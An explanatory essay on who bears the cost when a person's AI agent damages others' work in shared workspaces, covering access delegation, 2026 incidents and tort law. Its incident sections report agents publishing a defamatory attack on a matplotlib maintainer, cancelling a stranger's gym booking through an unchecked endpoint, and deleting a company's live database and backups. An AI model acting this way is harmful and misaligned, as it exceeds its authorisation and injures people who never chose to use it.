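# When One Person's AI Agent Harms Other People in a Shared Workspace

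## How one person's agent comes to act on other people's work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, such as editing files, sending messages or running commands, with little step-by-step supervision. People now give agents access to places where others also work, such as code repositories, document folders, booking systems and servers. When an agent deletes or publishes something by mistake, the loss often falls on someone who never chose to use it. People disagree about who should bear that loss. Some would place it on the agent's user, meaning the person who started the agent and gave it access. Others would place it on the company that made the agent, or on whoever controls the shared workspace. A fourth group wants a common pool to repair the damage before anyone argues about blame.

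### What an agent is

Definitions of an agent vary but overlap a good deal. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that can decide and act on their own, under limited human supervision, to reach complex goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, applies a stricter test. To be included, a system had to do most of a task without continuous input from its user and pursue a broad goal through several steps, in practice at least three unaided "tool calls" (requests to other software, such as opening a file). It also had to have write access to a computer and cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

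Write access matters most here because it lets an agent delete a file itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if a person follows it.

The language model inside an agent produces only text, and other software turns that text into action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness holds the login details, gives the model a set of tools, runs each command the model writes and returns the result, after which the model writes the next command. The user does not approve each step, which is much of the reason for having an agent. Because nobody is watching when a mistake happens, the harness or the workspace has to enforce any limit on what the agent can access.

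People no longer need technical skill to run an agent that can act on other people's work. UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes OpenClaw, a free agent program that spread very quickly in early 2026. It runs continuously in the background on the user's machine and, by default, reads a checklist every 30 minutes. It can read files, send email, run commands and operate the browser, and its user directs it through WhatsApp or a similar app without writing code. One user's agent reportedly filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance denial without being told to. An OpenClaw maintainer warned that people who cannot use a command line should not expect to use the program safely.

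### Three ways into a shared workspace

Workspaces grant rights to accounts. An agent therefore has to use somebody's account or get one of its own.

The simplest way for an agent to reach other people's work is through its user's own login. An agent that operates a browser can use any site the user has already signed in to, and the site registers the agent's clicks as the user's. Many workplaces use single sign-on, where one login opens a whole set of services, so a user who means to give the agent access to one application may also give it access to several others. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of the instruction "Update the project". It doesn't authorise the agent to edit a coworker's record or read an unrelated message, but the browser session may well allow both.

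An agent usually gets access to code through a stored access token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, written for users of the code-hosting site, a token has the same permissions as its owner, minus any the owner has excluded by narrowing its scope (the set of resources and actions that a permission covers). A programmer who can edit forty repositories and issues an unrestricted token for a job in one of them therefore lets the agent edit all forty.

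Logins and personal tokens both give an agent delegated access, which means it acts through rights that its user holds. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* contrasts this with autonomous access, where an administrator grants rights directly to the agent's own identity. On GitHub, an agent can have its own identity as a "GitHub App", which an organisation installs on chosen repositories with chosen permissions. According to Microsoft's *Key concepts*, agents with autonomous access typically do work such as watching network logs or running scheduled maintenance.

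How an agent gets access affects what other people see afterwards. When an application uses GitHub's system for acting on a user's behalf, GitHub shows the action as the user's, carried out via that application. An application that acts as a bot acts independently of any particular user. In one of Microsoft's arrangements for delegated access, the agent exchanges the user's token for the ability to act as the user. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from humans and to link each agent to a specific user. But their first project covers only agents inside an enterprise and leaves out those from untrusted outsiders, which are the agents that a volunteer running a public software project encounters.

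No credential settles whether the agent *should* have done what it did. According to Shi and DiFranzo, credentials for a repository establish what is technically possible, and the limits of the task are a separate matter. If Ana's login lets her delete any file in a folder, an agent using that login can also delete any of them, including files she would never delete.

### How software projects handle changes

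Much of the argument about agents takes place in software projects, which have their own vocabulary for shared work. A repository is a project's folder and the history of every file in it. A commit is one saved change, with a record of what changed, when, and under whose name. Someone without the right to edit a repository directly can still offer a pull request, a proposed change that others discuss and then accept or reject. Merging a pull request adds the change to the project. A maintainer, often a volunteer, manages the repository and reviews contributions.

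This arrangement offers more protection than most shared folders have. A second person can look at a change before it takes effect, and the project can usually reverse a bad merge. But review only helps with changes that go through it. An agent whose user has write access may be able to change the shared copy directly, and a "force push" overwrites that copy with the sender's version even if the two conflict. Workspace owners, the people or organisations that set permissions, can block both actions if they think to do so.

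### What other people can lose

The most obvious harm is destroyed or altered work, as when an agent deletes a document, overwrites a record or rewrites a colleague's code. With a good version history, people may be able to restore the files within minutes, but Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring a snapshot does not retract notifications already sent or undo what other software has already done with the bad version.

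An agent can also take up other people's time with review and repair. This is easy to overlook because nothing may end up broken. A maintainer who reads a long, plausible, wrong pull request and rejects it has protected the project but still lost an afternoon. If the agent can produce such requests faster than people can read them, the readers do almost all of the work.

An agent can also expose confidential material. It may run a command that reveals a password, or move private data into an application where more people can see it. Undoing the leak does little good, because others may have copied the material before anyone noticed. The owner can at least change a leaked password, but not a leaked medical record.

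If an agent sends a message in an employee's name, it can damage the reputation of that employee, who has to answer for words they did not write. If the message contains a false statement about someone else, it can damage that person's reputation too, and they may have a claim for defamation.

Finally, a person can lose a place or a booking. Shi and DiFranzo mention an agent that cancels travel for another passenger. If the seat has gone to someone else, the passenger may be unable to get it back. Compensation is then the only remedy left, and it doesn't fully make up for missing an event such as a wedding.

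These categories overlap, and one mistake can cause several of them at once, but it is useful to separate them because their remedies differ so much. Backups, for example, help with deleted files but not with leaked secrets or lost time.

### Ana's folder

Suppose Ana shares a project folder with three colleagues and tells her agent to tidy it. The agent works through her login and deletes several files that it mistakes for duplicates. Each colleague loses 12 hours, and an outside client who was waiting for the work misses a deadline worth $5,000.

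| Who | Loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Three colleagues | 3 × 12 hours × $60 an hour | $2,160 |
| Outside client | Missed deadline | $5,000 |
| Ana | None | $0 |
| Total | | $7,160 |

Ana had the right to delete files in the folder, her instruction was ordinary, and no hacker interfered. About 70 percent of the loss falls on the client, who had no account in the folder and no way to protect anything in it. For simplicity, the example counts the $2,160 as the colleagues' loss, though their employer would bear it if they are salaried.

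The person who gave permission and the people who need a remedy are different here, which is common with shared access. Ana's colleagues accepted long ago that she could edit their files, relying on her to recognise a live draft or ask. When she lets an agent use her access, its judgment replaces hers, and nothing requires her to tell anyone. She saves time, but her colleagues and the client bear most of the risk. That risk depends on how many people need the folder and has little to do with how much the tidying was worth to her.

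Ana also has the best evidence. She can look up her instruction and perhaps the agent's log of its actions, while her colleagues may see only that some files are missing, and the client sees only that the delivery is late.

Published work on agents acknowledges effects on other people much more often than it describes what those people can do about them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers. Thirty clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action. Just one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed. That document was general work on contestable AI and did not concern a running agent. The counts call for some caution because a single main coder assigned the categories and the sample was chosen for its technical detail. They also cover only what developers and researchers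 write down. A product may have a complaints desk that no paper mentions, though affected people cannot use it if they have no way to find it.

### The legal vocabulary

Contracts settle many disputes about who pays. Ana's agent came with terms of service, and the client presumably has a contract with somebody for the late work. But her colleagues probably have no contract with the agent's maker, and a stranger would have none with anyone involved. The law that applies to them is mostly tort law, the rules on remedying harm that one party wrongfully causes another. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) summarizes US tort law, most of which comes from the states and from judges' decisions in earlier cases.

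Negligence is liability for carelessness. The injured person must ordinarily prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, as a driver does to pedestrians; the defendant breached that duty; there was an injury of a kind the law recognises; and the breach caused it. Causation requires both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was direct enough. This second requirement typically limits liability to foreseeable injuries, meaning those the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. In Ana's case, the argument would be over whether a reasonable person in her position would have expected a tidying agent to delete live files.

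Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another committed. An employer, for example, may have to pay when an employee drives carelessly on company business. English law does not appear to extend this rule to AI agents. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on AI harms in July 2026. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises its position: an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using AI. Ana's employer might therefore have to pay if she was careless. If she took reasonable care and the agent deleted the files anyway, her employer would not be vicariously liable, because she did nothing wrong.

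Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. Its best-known form is product liability, under which a commercial seller pays for injuries that a defective product causes. One justification is that a business can usually absorb or insure against the loss better than the injured person. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective when the seller sold it and that the defect caused the harm. An agent may not legally be a product at all. In England, Whittaker reports, software on its own probably does not count as "goods" under the strict-liability statute, so the statute would cover a robot but probably not Ana's agent. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform there, intends to review the point.

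The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue, than claims for bodily injury or damaged property. This could matter more to Ana's client than any of the rules above, because the client's $5,000 loss looks purely economic. The colleagues might argue that deleted files are damaged property and that their hours are the cost of repair, which is a stronger argument but far from certain to succeed. Even if Ana was plainly careless, the law might therefore leave most of the $7,160 loss with the people who suffered it.

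Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend AI developers' duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. That would seem to cover an agent that emptied a stranger's bank account, but probably not one that mistook three people's drafts for duplicates, so even this reform might not help the client.

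## Recorded cases and who bore the cost

Ana's folder is an invented example, but in several similar real incidents in 2026, someone's agent reportedly damaged another person's work, reputation or place in a queue. Most of what the public knows about each case comes from one person with a stake in it, and in one case the company concerned denies that any agent was involved.

### The matplotlib maintainer

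Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. By early 2026 the project was receiving a surge of poor contributions made with coding agents. The maintainers had responded by requiring any new code to involve a human who can show that they understand the change.

In February an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request offering matplotlib a small speed improvement. The maintainers had labelled the task as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh had spotted the improvement himself and had spent longer describing and measuring it than the code would have taken to write, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. He closed the pull request under the project's rule.

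The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, attacking Shambaugh by name, and linked to it from the pull request discussion. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice, blamed his decision on insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. It later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

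The agent's user came forward anonymously after six days and described the episode as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The user had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the user's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about. The user had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

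The user said they supervised the agent only through messages of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, the user usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The user denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the user told it to act more professionally.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file, and the user published this agent's file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. Its only firm rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. The agent could edit the file itself, and the user did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, because it had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get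 around a model's safety training.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the user ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. Part of the evidence for autonomy is that the agent researched and wrote two posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have. Shambaugh also analysed the account's GitHub activity and found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in.

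That record is good evidence that software was doing the work, but much weaker evidence that nobody typed an instruction along the way, because the user could message the agent at any time and nobody else has the full logs. One sentence of the user's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, but the user is anonymous, so there is no way to check.

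Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. He reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some people. He also thinks he got off lightly because he already knew how such agents worked, had removed his details from data brokers' lists, and had the time to answer.

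Shambaugh was harmed a second time when Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran an article about the affair containing quotations he had never written or spoken. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh was able to get that correction within days because he knew whom to ask.

The agent's user gave Shambaugh a conditional apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." There is no report of any payment. Shambaugh asked the user to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep its account visible as a public record. The account then became inactive. The maintainers had meanwhile re-examined the speed improvement and decided it was too fragile to accept from anyone.

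### The gym waiting list

Shambaugh at least knew what had happened to him. The person who lost a place on a Melbourne gym's waiting list probably still doesn't.

ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, published a story on 10 August 2026 about a man who used an AI agent to book gym classes, and The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells it in detail. The man, identified only as Andrew, found booking a chore and used OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude model, to do it. The agent discovered that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

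The agent replied that the gym's booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It had tested this on the person in first place, the cancellation had gone through, and Andrew was now third.

Andrew told the agent to undo the removal, and it answered, "Bad news. I can't add them back." The booking system checked who was asking when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, and it refused requests made on another customer's behalf. Only cancellations lacked this check, so the agent could remove a stranger from the waiting list but couldn't restore them, and they would have to rejoin at the back.

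Even Andrew gained little from the change. The stranger lost first place, while Andrew and the two people still ahead of him each moved up by one.

This agent also went further than Ana's, which used only rights she held. Andrew had no right to cancel other people's bookings, but his agent could cancel them because the booking system did not check whose they were.

Accounts differ on when the cancellation happened. The Next Web, citing the ABC, places it before Andrew asked to move up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes it as a response to his request. The order affects how much blame he deserves. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that Andrew had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. That objection is much weaker if the agent had already removed the stranger. The agent could have written the same message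 in either case, so the message doesn't show which account is right.

The evidence that anyone lost a place seems to come from Andrew and his agent. A language model can misreport its own actions, and the booking company told the ABC only that it does not discuss specific security matters. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Lawrence Bonk of Engadget noted the cynical reading that stories of overreaching agents help to advertise the technology. The messages are specific enough that the story is probably true, but the booking company's records would be stronger evidence than all the retellings.

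The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice that restated the ABC's report and added advice but no findings of its own (ASD, 2026). ASD told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, though most people would have considered booking a gym class to be one. It also recommended that a human review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users, which fits the case better.

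Andrew had the agent draft an email reporting the flaw to the booking company, and he approved it. That may protect future customers, but it did not return the lost place. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that liability might fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the booking system. Nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place, who would have to bring the claim, so the question of liability remains theoretical.

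### PocketOS and its customers

An agent's mistakes can harm the customers of the business using it. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups, and rental firms lost bookings.

Jer Crane, the founder, published his account on 25 April. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. Nobody can read a command, understand it and step in that quickly. Only a limit set beforehand or a backup out of the agent's reach would have helped.

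Crane blamed Cursor, the coding tool he was using, and Claude Opus, the model inside it. Many people online blamed Crane instead. The title of Baba Aissa's article translates as "It's entirely this guy's fault".

PocketOS was both the agent's user and one of its victims. Crane's company depended on the data, and having so much to lose evidently didn't prevent the accident. Taking less care with other people's property might explain Ana's case, since she lost nothing when her agent deleted the wrong files, but it doesn't explain Crane's well. The PocketOS case is some reason to doubt that making users pay for damage would by itself make them careful enough. It is only one case, though, and the prospect of paying might still change how other companies set up their agents.

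The data may have been recovered. In *Cruce de cables*, a Spanish post that seems to describe the same incident, Wicho (2026) calls the loss "fortunately temporary" and the company's cloud set-up questionable. Even so, a rental firm that can't see its bookings on a Saturday morning doesn't know who is coming to collect which car, and recovering the data on Monday doesn't help a family that needed a car that weekend.

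The rental firms had chosen PocketOS as a supplier, and any remedy would start with their contracts with it. Their customers were connected to PocketOS only through them. A driver left without a car would naturally complain to the rental firm, which had neither run the agent nor given it access to anything.

A similar accident had happened the month before at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. An agent deleted a database on infrastructure shared with a course platform. An agent working on one project can damage another that shares its infrastructure, including work by people who have never heard of the first project.

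### The television series and the disputed agent

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series, weeks before its premiere. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. According to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), the newspaper put the loss at hundreds of days of work. Many outlets covered the story, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

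TV4, the broadcaster, denies that AI deleted the series. Its investigation found that human error was responsible and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Mia Lindqvist, the programme director, attributed the trouble to a failed backup. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) also reports TV4's explanation. The raw footage survived, so the series could be re-edited, but the premiere moved from November into 2027.

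TV4 was investigating the loss of its own series, so it was not neutral. But its explanation is specific and unflattering, since TV4 admits both a mistaken deletion and a backup that did not work. On present evidence, the case should not count as harm by an agent.

It is still a useful comparison, because the editors have to redo the same work whether a colleague or an agent deleted the first version. A working backup would have spared them most of that work in either case. The contract between TV4 and Mastiff presumably determines who pays for the second edit.

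### What incident counts leave out

A handful of cases cannot show how often agents harm other people, and the published counts do not help much. The figure of 188 comes from Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which collects cases where agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it gains if businesses worry about agents. That is a reason to expect a broad definition of damage, though not to assume that the cases are false.

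Even a perfect list of 188 cases would not show how often agents' tasks go wrong, because that also depends on how many tasks they carried out. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million tasks, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. That difference could reasonably decide whether an employer bans agents or ignores the problem.

The count of incidents is unreliable too. Some incidents are missed because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about deleting their customers' data, and because some victims, like the gym customer, never learn that an agent was involved. Including stories like the Swedish one before anyone has checked them inflates the count. The total also depends on whether it includes break-ins during AI laboratories' own tests, and whether repeated edits by Copilot, a coding assistant, to colleagues' pull requests count as one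 incident or many.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its short entry on the gym case, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), describes responsibility in two different ways. The summary, which the site marks as AI-generated, says the agent exploited the flaw "autonomously", which points towards the agent and its maker. The explanation of why the monitor lists the case says the AI system was "used and misused", which points towards Andrew. A count of such entries to find out who is usually at fault would therefore partly reflect how they were worded.

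Lists like these are better for learning what can go wrong than how often it does. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent can delete a company's backups along with its data, and a workspace owner can act on that without knowing how common it is.

### Who paid

None of the accounts describes the agent's user, the agent's maker or the workspace's owner paying an affected person. This may be partly because cases that end in payment are less likely to become public. A customer who gets a quick refund has little reason to call a journalist, and a private settlement may forbid it.

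When a loss was reversed, it was because a copy had survived. Shambaugh's hours and the gym customer's place in the queue could not be restored from a copy.

The cases also differ in whether the victim had a contract with a supplier. The rental firms could complain to PocketOS, TV4 to Mastiff, and the gym customer to the gym, if they ever found out. The supplier is the obvious place to complain in each of these cases, though it may or may not have run the agent. Shambaugh was a volunteer and had no supplier, and the one person who might have owed him something was anonymous.

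| Case | Who ran the agent | Who else lost, and what | What came back | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | An anonymous individual | Shambaugh: hours of unpaid time and harm to his reputation | A conditional apology | None reported |
| Melbourne gym | Andrew, a customer | An unidentified customer: first place on a waiting list | Nothing | None reported |
| PocketOS | The company itself | Car rental firms: bookings | The data, apparently | Unclear |
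| *The Challenge Sverige* | Nobody, according to TV4 | TV4 and Mastiff: a finished edit and the November premiere | Raw footage survived | Unclear |

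## The view that the agent's user should pay

In most of the recorded cases, the obvious person to ask for money was whoever had started the agent. Ana chose to use one, told it what to do and decided how much access it had. (Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over whether a user's permission is enough.) She gets the time it saves, and she can stop it. Her colleagues and the client made none of these choices and didn't benefit, so if someone has to bear a loss that nobody intended, it seems unfair for it to be them.

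Making the user pay also gives her a reason to consider the risk to other people. Suppose the tidying saves Ana an hour, worth $60, while the accident costs other people $7,160. Letting the agent run unattended is then worthwhile overall only if the chance of the accident is below 60 in 7,160, or about one in 119. If Ana never pays for accidents, it is worthwhile to her at any risk. Making her pay changes that, without anyone having to write rules on when people may use agents. She can also judge the risk better than the agent's maker can, because she knows that the folder holds live drafts. Incentives should prevent some accidents, though the PocketOS accident suggests they will not prevent all of them.

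Under the strict version of this view, Ana pays whenever her agent damages other people's work, however careful she was. Under a milder version, she pays only if she was careless, which is roughly the existing law of negligence. The arguments from choice and benefit mostly support the strict version, since Ana chose the agent and gained from it whether or not she was careful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats strict liability for whoever deploys an agent as an open legal question, and warns that it would discourage people from using agents if they had no way to manage or insure the risk.

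### What users have already agreed to

GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since April 2026, do not allow bots to register accounts, but a human may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. That person accepts the terms on the account's behalf, supplies a valid email address and is responsible for what the account does. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

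When an agent works through its user's own account, as Ana's does, a broader clause makes the user responsible for all activity under that account. In both cases, a human is responsible to GitHub for what the agent does.

The terms are a contract between GitHub and each user. GitHub can enforce them by closing an account, but they do not promise other users any money. Users also agree to release GitHub from any claims over their disputes with each other, and GitHub's summary of that clause includes the words "we will not be involved". A maintainer could perhaps use the machine account clause as evidence of who was in charge, but would still need a legal claim of their own.

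The agent makers' terms are similar. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for the actions its agents take and the content they share on the user's behalf. The terms also require users to oversee the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing what the agent does.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", a term that covers operating software and interacting with other systems. Anthropic warns that Actions may contain errors or work differently from what the user intended, and tells users not to rely on them without independent confirmation. Confirming every Action would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

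Anthropic also limits what it will owe a consumer to $100 or the last six months of payments, whichever is greater. If Ana pays $20 a month, the limit is $120. It does not bind her colleagues, who never agreed to it. But if they sued Anthropic and won, Anthropic could try to recover the money from Ana, because she agreed to cover claims arising from her use of the service. Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions do not allow all of its limits, and its business customers have separate terms.

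Loyal Agents (2026), a project that wants AI companies to accept duties of loyalty to their users, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April. All four made users bear the risk of their own actions, with no material difference for paying subscribers.

Agreement among sellers is weak evidence that a rule is fair, because the sellers wrote the terms and the people whose files are at risk had no part in them. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a related objection, that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. The objection applies with more force to someone using an agent to tidy a folder. Still, the terms do give users notice, so Ana would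 struggle to argue that nobody had told her to supervise the agent.

### Blaming the agent

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Ana could not use that defence under this law.

The section leaves every other defence in place. She could still present evidence that her conduct did not cause the loss, that she could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, such as the agent's maker or whoever ran the folder without backups. The original bill did not spell this out, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet objected that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about the AI system. Amendments in September 2025 clarified the point, according to the California Legislature's later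 analysis, *AB 316* (2025).

The law probably changes few outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives no example of a defendant winning with this argument, but it describes Air Canada's failed attempt. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterward. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

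AB 316 takes the excuse away from agent makers as well as users. It supports the idea that some person or company must answer for an agent, but it gives no reason to make Ana pay rather than the company that built her agent. Her colleagues would still have to prove every part of their claim.

### A negligence claim against Ana

Lawyers disagree about how well negligence law applies to agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports that many scholars think AI is too different from earlier technology for developers and deployers to be liable in tort. But MacKenzie (2025), a retired US judge, suggests in *AI Tort Liability* that the existing principles may be enough.

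The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sides with the optimists. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm. According to Whittaker, it concludes that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The statement binds no court, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. Few AI cases have reached the English courts, so for now the statement is one of the better guides to how they would treat Ana.

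Ana's colleagues would first have to show that she owed them a duty of care. Her use of AI makes little difference to whether she did. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care whether or not AI helps read the scan. Ana presumably owes her colleagues the same care over shared files whether she deletes them herself or has an agent do it. A duty to the client would be harder to establish, and a duty to a stranger who depends on the project's work harder still, because English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an open-ended class of people.

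Then the colleagues would have to show a breach. Ana could have copied the folder first, or asked the agent to list the files it meant to delete. If reading the list takes ten minutes, worth $10, and would reliably catch the mistake, it is worth doing whenever the risk of the accident is above one in 716. Judges weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent, though they rarely do this calculation explicitly.

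According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce considers professionals likely to be negligent if they fail to oversee an AI system's output or to check that a new system suits the task. Ana is not selling a professional service when she tidies a folder, so a court might expect less of her, though it would probably still ask why she had not kept a copy.

Ana might reply that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. People disagree about how well users can foresee what agents do, but Blycha and colleagues argue that, legally, only the *kind* of harm has to be foreseeable. If Ana could foresee that a tidying agent might delete the wrong files, it would not matter that she could not say which ones.

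The claim could easily fail on causation. Ana's colleagues have to show that her carelessness caused the loss, not just that she was careless and her agent deleted the files. If she was careless in not asking for a list, they have to show that she would probably have spotted the live drafts on it. If the drafts looked like duplicates to her too, reading the list wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

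Ana also has most of the evidence. A&O Shearman reports that English courts can draw inferences, or treat a claimant's evidence more generously, when a defendant's failure to keep records has added to the uncertainty. Experts could also run simulations to compare what happens with different instructions or limits, but a log would be better evidence because an agent may behave differently on a second attempt.

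The colleagues may have an easier task if several people were careless, for example if the maker negligently supplied a faulty agent and Ana negligently failed to supervise it. English law sometimes accepts proof that each party "materially contributed" to the damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this to AI.

The colleagues could recover less if they were careless themselves. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's view that contributory negligence, the injured person's share of the fault, can reduce liability but never remove it. If a court held the colleagues 20 percent responsible for keeping no backups, their $2,160 would fall to $1,728.

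### Whether lost files and hours count as damage

Even if the colleagues prove all of this, they may recover nothing, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which summarises the taskforce's draft, reports that the negligence analysis is essentially the same for physical and economic loss. In practice, the difficulty in economic loss cases is usually establishing a duty of care.

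The classic English example is *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a Court of Appeal case from 1972. Contractors carelessly cut the cable that supplied a factory with electricity. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the profit it lost on further batches it could have melted if the power had stayed on, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

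Much therefore depends on whether a deleted file counts as damaged property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the same court held that nobody can physically possess a database, so a company could not keep one as security for an unpaid bill. That was not a negligence case, and Ana's colleagues could argue that deletion physically alters the disk. But with cloud storage, the disk belongs to the storage company and still works. The argument might succeed in one country and fail in another, and nobody would want to pay to litigate it over $2,160.

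The claim for lost time also depends on whether deleted drafts count as damaged property. In *Aerospace Publishing v Thames Water* (2007), a burst water main flooded a publisher's archive. The Court of Appeal accepted that a business can claim for staff time diverted to dealing with such damage, even if it would have paid the staff anyway, provided the disruption was significant. But that archive consisted of physical papers and photographs. If deleted drafts aren't damaged property, the colleagues' 36 hours are probably just another economic loss.

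A volunteer maintainer who wastes an afternoon on an agent's bad pull request has an even weaker claim, since the agent damaged nothing and the maintainer wasn't being paid. The client never owned the files, so it probably can't recover its $5,000 either, unless Ana had taken on some responsibility to it directly.

Harm to reputation falls under defamation law. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce would treat someone as a publisher if they took part in the publication or authorised it, which is more likely if they reviewed the AI's output beforehand. A user who reads a post before the agent publishes it may therefore be easier to sue than one who never looks. This poor incentive is partly offset because, according to Whittaker, several common defences are not available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed.

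### Employees and volunteers

Ana's employer can be vicariously liable for her carelessness only if the wrong is closely enough connected to her job, and tidying a project folder looks like part of that job. It probably would not matter much that the employer had never approved the agent, because she was using it to do the employer's work. The connection would be weaker if she had been using an agent to sell her old furniture, even on her office laptop.

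Vicarious liability does not arise if Ana was careful, but an organisation keeps some duties even when someone else does the work. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust (a body that runs public hospitals) that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If the tool is defective and harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. A&O Shearman adds that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, though it could then seek a contribution from the developer.

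Employers have a comparable duty to provide their staff with a safe system of work. But that duty protects staff from injury, so it is unlikely to help colleagues whose drafts have disappeared.

If Ana's colleagues are salaried, most of her case can be settled without any of this. Their employer bears the $2,160. The client can claim for late delivery under its contract with the firm, generally without having to show that anyone was careless. The contract may limit the claim, but contract law has no general rule against recovering purely economic loss.

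Suppose instead that Ana and the others are volunteers on a free software project. They probably have no contract with one another that covers lost work, and no employer pays for the repair. If the "client" is a company that relies on the software without paying for it, nobody has promised it a delivery date.

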